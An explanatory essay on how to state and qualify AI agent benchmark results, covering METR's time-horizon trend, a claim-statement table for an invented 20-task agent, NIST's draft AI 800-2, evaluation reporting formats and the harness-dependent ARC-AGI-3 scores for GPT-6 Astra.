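The reply works better for the whole period than for recent months. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated by a factor of two and the shortest were accurate, the true span would be 12 doublings, and the true doubling time would be only about 8% longer. But in the nine months after METR published the method, horizons grew about sixfold, doubling every 3.5 months. If the latest horizons were overestimated by a factor of two, they grew threefold, doubling every 5.7 months. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

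Projecting the trend to month-long work also assumes that agents will keep improving at the same rate on tasks much longer than those that established it. A METR author stands by the original projection that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon around 2030. A month is 167 working hours, and the longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes less than a fifth that long. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

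## Writing the limits into the report

Suppose the evaluator of the invented benchmark has repaired and rerun the two doubtful tasks. The agent fixed the faulty program again, this time without internet access, but it misread the chart when it could no longer find the figures in a nearby file. Its final score is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the evaluator must explain to others what that means.

The evaluator needs a claim statement, a short text that combines the result with the information readers need to judge how far it applies. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI research systems, recommends reporting the task, the intended claim, the version of the data, the scoring method, the sample and the conditions under which the result applies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials with human participants,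 but its recommendation that researchers state what further evidence they would need to extend a claim also suits benchmarks. An evaluator can also state what evidence would overturn the claim.

### The parts of a claim statement

| Part | Entry for the invented agent |
|---|---|
| System and harness | The exact version of the model, the company that ran it, and the harness with its tools and instructions |
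| Tasks and their origin | 20 tasks in four families, all written by the evaluator and all with complete instructions |
| Conditions and budget | One attempt at each task, with a limit of four hours; two tasks repaired and rerun after a check of the logs |
| Result | 15 of 20 passed; 95% interval for similar tasks, 53% to 89% |
| Population | Tasks with complete instructions, built to the same four recipes |
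| Assumptions | The 20 tasks are typical of those recipes and independent of each other, and the grader is now correct |
| Conclusions not supported | That the agent can handle incomplete instructions, succeed every time, or do a whole job such as software engineering |
| Evidence that would extend the claim | Results on jobs drawn at random from a firm's records |
| Evidence that would overturn it | Seven or fewer passes on 20 new tasks built to the same recipes |

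The first row needs more than a product name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one lets it process less text at a time. It also tells evaluators to record how much reasoning effort they requested and whether the model's safeguards were on.

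The interval applies to the population in the fifth row. It's slightly too narrow because it doesn't account for the task families, so the evaluator could say "roughly 50% to 90%".

The last row works best with a number, because without one the evaluator could explain away almost any later result. If the agent were equally good at the old and new tasks, a gap as wide as 15 passes against seven would occur only about one time in 40.

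Evaluators can fill in most of the table before the agent runs. The International Network describes preregistration, a practice borrowed from other sciences, as agreeing on the experiments and even on draft reports of the results before testing starts. An evaluator who has already written that the benchmark covers "tasks with complete instructions" will find it harder to broaden that to "office work" after seeing a good score.

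### Official guidance and its legal force

NIST has drafted guidance that deals with the wording of claims directly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft, known as AI 800-2, which the agency released in January 2026 and opened for comments until the end of March. The International Network was still linking to that draft in July. (The centre at NIST behind it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

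The last of the nine practices in NIST's draft is called "Report Qualified Claims". The three practices on reporting also cover analyzing uncertainty and sharing data, and NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages. In the draft, an agent's harness and its budget of time, tokens and money are test settings.

In its comments on the draft, Princeton University supported the practice on qualified claims and proposed adding whether people will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The invented agent, at 75%, might save time for an office worker who reviews every change, but nobody should let it change the firm's calendar unsupervised.

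The International Network, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its document to define precisely what they are measuring and to acknowledge what the definition excludes, since this limits what they can claim from the results. The document does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out agent evaluations, although the Network says many of the document's practices apply to them. An evaluator with a small agent benchmark will therefore find more direct help in the NIST draft.

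The International Network recommends adjusting prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 20 tasks, that would leave only four to six to score, too few for a useful interval. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. For a small benchmark, writing a few separate practice tasks for these adjustments makes more sense. An evaluator who did adjust the prompts on the scored tasks has to disclose this in the claim statement, because the score may overstate performance on new tasks.

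The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers this subject more briefly but is closer to the law. According to the International Network, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the result is correct for the test itself and isn't due to a faulty grader or a leaked answer. Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get much the same result.

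None of these documents is binding in itself. NIST calls its practices voluntary, the International Network offers advice, and companies choose whether to sign the EU Code. However, the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. The duty concerns the evaluation, so a company could run a valid and reproducible test and still describe the result too broadly in its advertising.

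### Reporting formats

Several groups have designed standard formats for reporting evaluations. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) started with tests of whether AI models could help with chemical and biological weapons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes it as a set of criteria in six areas, meant to make reports reproducible and comparable. STREAM covers benchmarks but not trials with human participants. Dhar and colleagues proposed another format, EvalCards, in November 2025.

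*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) takes a different approach from EvalCards, despite the similar name. Most earlier formats give evaluators another form to fill in, which Reuel and colleagues argue is why few people use them. Their system collects what is already public about a model, a benchmark and a test run into one record. In their comparison, STREAM and EvalCards each cover part of what a report should contain, but neither includes records of individual runs or monitors what evaluators publish. The comparison is useful, although it comes from the makers of a competing format.

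Each record specifies which test a score belongs to. For example, the record for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" lists the score as accuracy on MATH-500, a single test in the MATH family, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Without the record, the score could be mistaken for a result on the whole of MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The system then notes who reported the score and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, and differences between reports of the same score.

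Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

| What the records contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Agent results without an evaluation plan or the limits on the run | 100% |
| Median share of the 28 documentation fields with an entry, per benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with a score from only one party | 98.2% |

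Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers reported none.

These figures probably exaggerate how much evaluators leave out. The system takes its data from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so a setting that a developer published only in a long PDF could count as missing. The 10.7% is three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplies many of those fields, so the median benchmark had none. Still, a reader using the same public sources faces the same gaps. The missing limits on agent runs matter especially when a larger budget can double a score.

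In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation (51.9%), independent reports of the same score differed by more than the 5% threshold. The share was only 7.2% across all the model and benchmark pairs that several parties had reported, so the higher figure doesn't describe disagreement in general. Chance alone could also produce a difference above the threshold, since two runs of a 20-task benchmark would exceed it if they differed by two passes.

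A complete record can still accompany an exaggerated claim. The 28 fields include the benchmark's intended uses and known limitations, but none of the four checks compares a developer's announcement with the evidence.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Leaving the harness out of a report can greatly change what a score appears to show. ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long run.

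Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different companies, because the standard harness doesn't favour any of them. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software designed for it, which is closer to what a customer with access to the same features would get. The International Network similarly says that how strictly evaluators should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, though it wants graders to be the same for every model.

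The same model got both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness. The 99.9% is therefore not comparable with another model's score on the standard harness.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The International Network defines a test as saturated when it no longer separates the highest-scoring models. ARC-AGI-3 may meet that definition when run with OpenAI's features, where hardly any points are left to gain, but with the standard harness a better model could still gain up to 37 points. The claim therefore depends on the harness, which the quoted phrase doesn't mention.

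ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). A statement like this belongs in the row for unsupported conclusions, because many readers would infer AGI from a near-perfect score on a test with "AGI" in its name. A sound headline, hardly longer than OpenAI's, would be "GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management."

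### Three statements about the invented agent

An enthusiastic evaluator might summarise the 20 tasks like this:

> With a success rate of 85%, the agent can do software engineering and everyday office work on its own.

The 85% should be replaced first, because it includes three passes that turned out to be invalid. "15 of 20" is a better replacement than "75%" because it also shows how small the test was. "Software engineering" should become "small program repairs and new programs", because no task involved reviewing a colleague's code or finding out what a customer wanted. "Everyday office work" should become "changes to spreadsheets, calendars and mailboxes". "On its own" suggests that nobody needs to check the results, but the agent failed a quarter of the tasks and had only one recorded attempt at most of them. "Can do" should become "completed", which describes what happened.

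A nervous evaluator might go too far the other way:

> The agent passed some tasks in a small test, which tells us nothing about its abilities.

This statement is also wrong. Three valid builds prove that the agent can write at least some programs that take a person several hours. The total is also evidence that the agent's true success rate on such tasks is above 50%, because at 50%, if the tasks were independent, it would pass 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time. The word "some" omits the exact count, which the evaluator knows, and a manager who read this statement might rule out a worthwhile trial. The evaluator should restore the count and replace "nothing" with the specific questions the test left open.

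A sound statement gives the result and its main limit in the first sentence:

> The agent completed 15 of 20 computer tasks with complete instructions, but we don't know how it handles incomplete ones. We wrote the tasks, which were small program repairs, questions about charts and screenshots, changes in office tools, and new programs that take a person several hours. The agent had one scored attempt at each, with a four-hour limit. If these 20 are typical of tasks built to the same recipes, its success rate on those tasks is probably between 50% and 90%. The results don't show that it would succeed every time, or that it could do a programmer's or office worker's whole job. To find out how much of a firm's work it can do, we would test it on jobs drawn at random from the firm's records.

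An appendix can list the model's version, the full settings, the result for each task and the score that would overturn the claim. It should also record that two of the 20 scores came from reruns of repaired tasks. That detail matters to anyone repeating the test, but hardly at all to a manager deciding whether to try the agent.

### Whether caveats survive retelling

Most people will never see the evaluator's own text. Kwa, first author on METR's time-horizon paper, told MIT Technology Review in early 2026 that he expected the hype to strip out the caveats whatever METR did. METR had already published long explanations of what its chart does and doesn't measure. His expectation is based on watching what happened to one of the best-known charts in AI, not on measuring how often caveats disappear.

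Some caveats do survive in news coverage. When Newsroom America relayed MIT Technology Review's later report on METR's longer tasks, its headline said that AI gains continued "on verifiable tasks". The limit was part of the finding, so dropping it would have changed the news. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* also passed on NIST's warning against overinterpreting the first results of its new testing programme, and the reason for it. Each caveat was short enough to fit in one sentence.

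In other cases the broad wording comes from the test's developer, who gives no caveat for the reporter to repeat. FedScoop's article about the renamed centre also describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the company Scale AI. A researcher at Scale said the team wanted to study, among other things, how much "uplift" a novice could get from a language model. The results in the article are the models' own scores, which were generally about 50%, with the best at about 67%. Those scores can't show how much a novice would gain. Researchers would need to have novices attempt the work, some with a model and some without, to measure that.

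Inconsistent use of the word "uplift" adds to the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. A caveat about uplift could therefore mislead readers even if it is repeated in full.

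These few examples can't show which wording works best, but an experiment could. Researchers could randomly give people one of three versions of the invented agent's result: with the limit in the first sentence, with the same limit in the last paragraph, or without it. They would then ask each reader whether the test showed that the agent could handle a vague request from a customer. Suppose 60% of readers wrongly said yes when the limit came last, and 45% did when it came first. The researchers would need about 175 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 295 at the stricter 0.5% level that the guidelines set for new causal claims.

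### Putting the limit in the headline

Even without such an experiment, there is a good case for putting the most important limit in the headline sentence. People quote headlines, and a limit that is part of the result is harder to remove than one in a later section. "15 of 20 tasks with complete instructions" is particularly hard to shorten misleadingly, whereas people can quote "75% success" without mentioning the tasks at all.

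One objection is that people don't read long caveats, and that a headline full of them would be unreadable. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues support the first point. All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways, because officials have little time to piece together technical details. The system therefore has a summary view that explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, what its main caveat is and who it is for. Two interviewees praised the system, one for saving time, but their praise doesn't show that people understood the caveats. The researchers plan further usability studies.

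Given this objection, the headline should state only one limit, usually the one that would most change the reader's decision. For the software firm's manager, the lack of tasks with incomplete instructions matters more than whether the agent had one attempt or five, because such jobs could pull the agent's success rate well below 75%. A developer comparing two agents would care more about whether they used the same harness.

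One report may therefore need different headlines for different readers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticizes NIST's practice on qualified claims for being written for technical readers. The group, which advocates independent credentials for AI agents, says that insurers already use evaluation results to price liability cover. An insurer may not know how to use a confidence interval, but would understand "failed five of 20 tasks, including one where it moved a meeting to the wrong day". The evaluator can report the same results this way without changing the claim.
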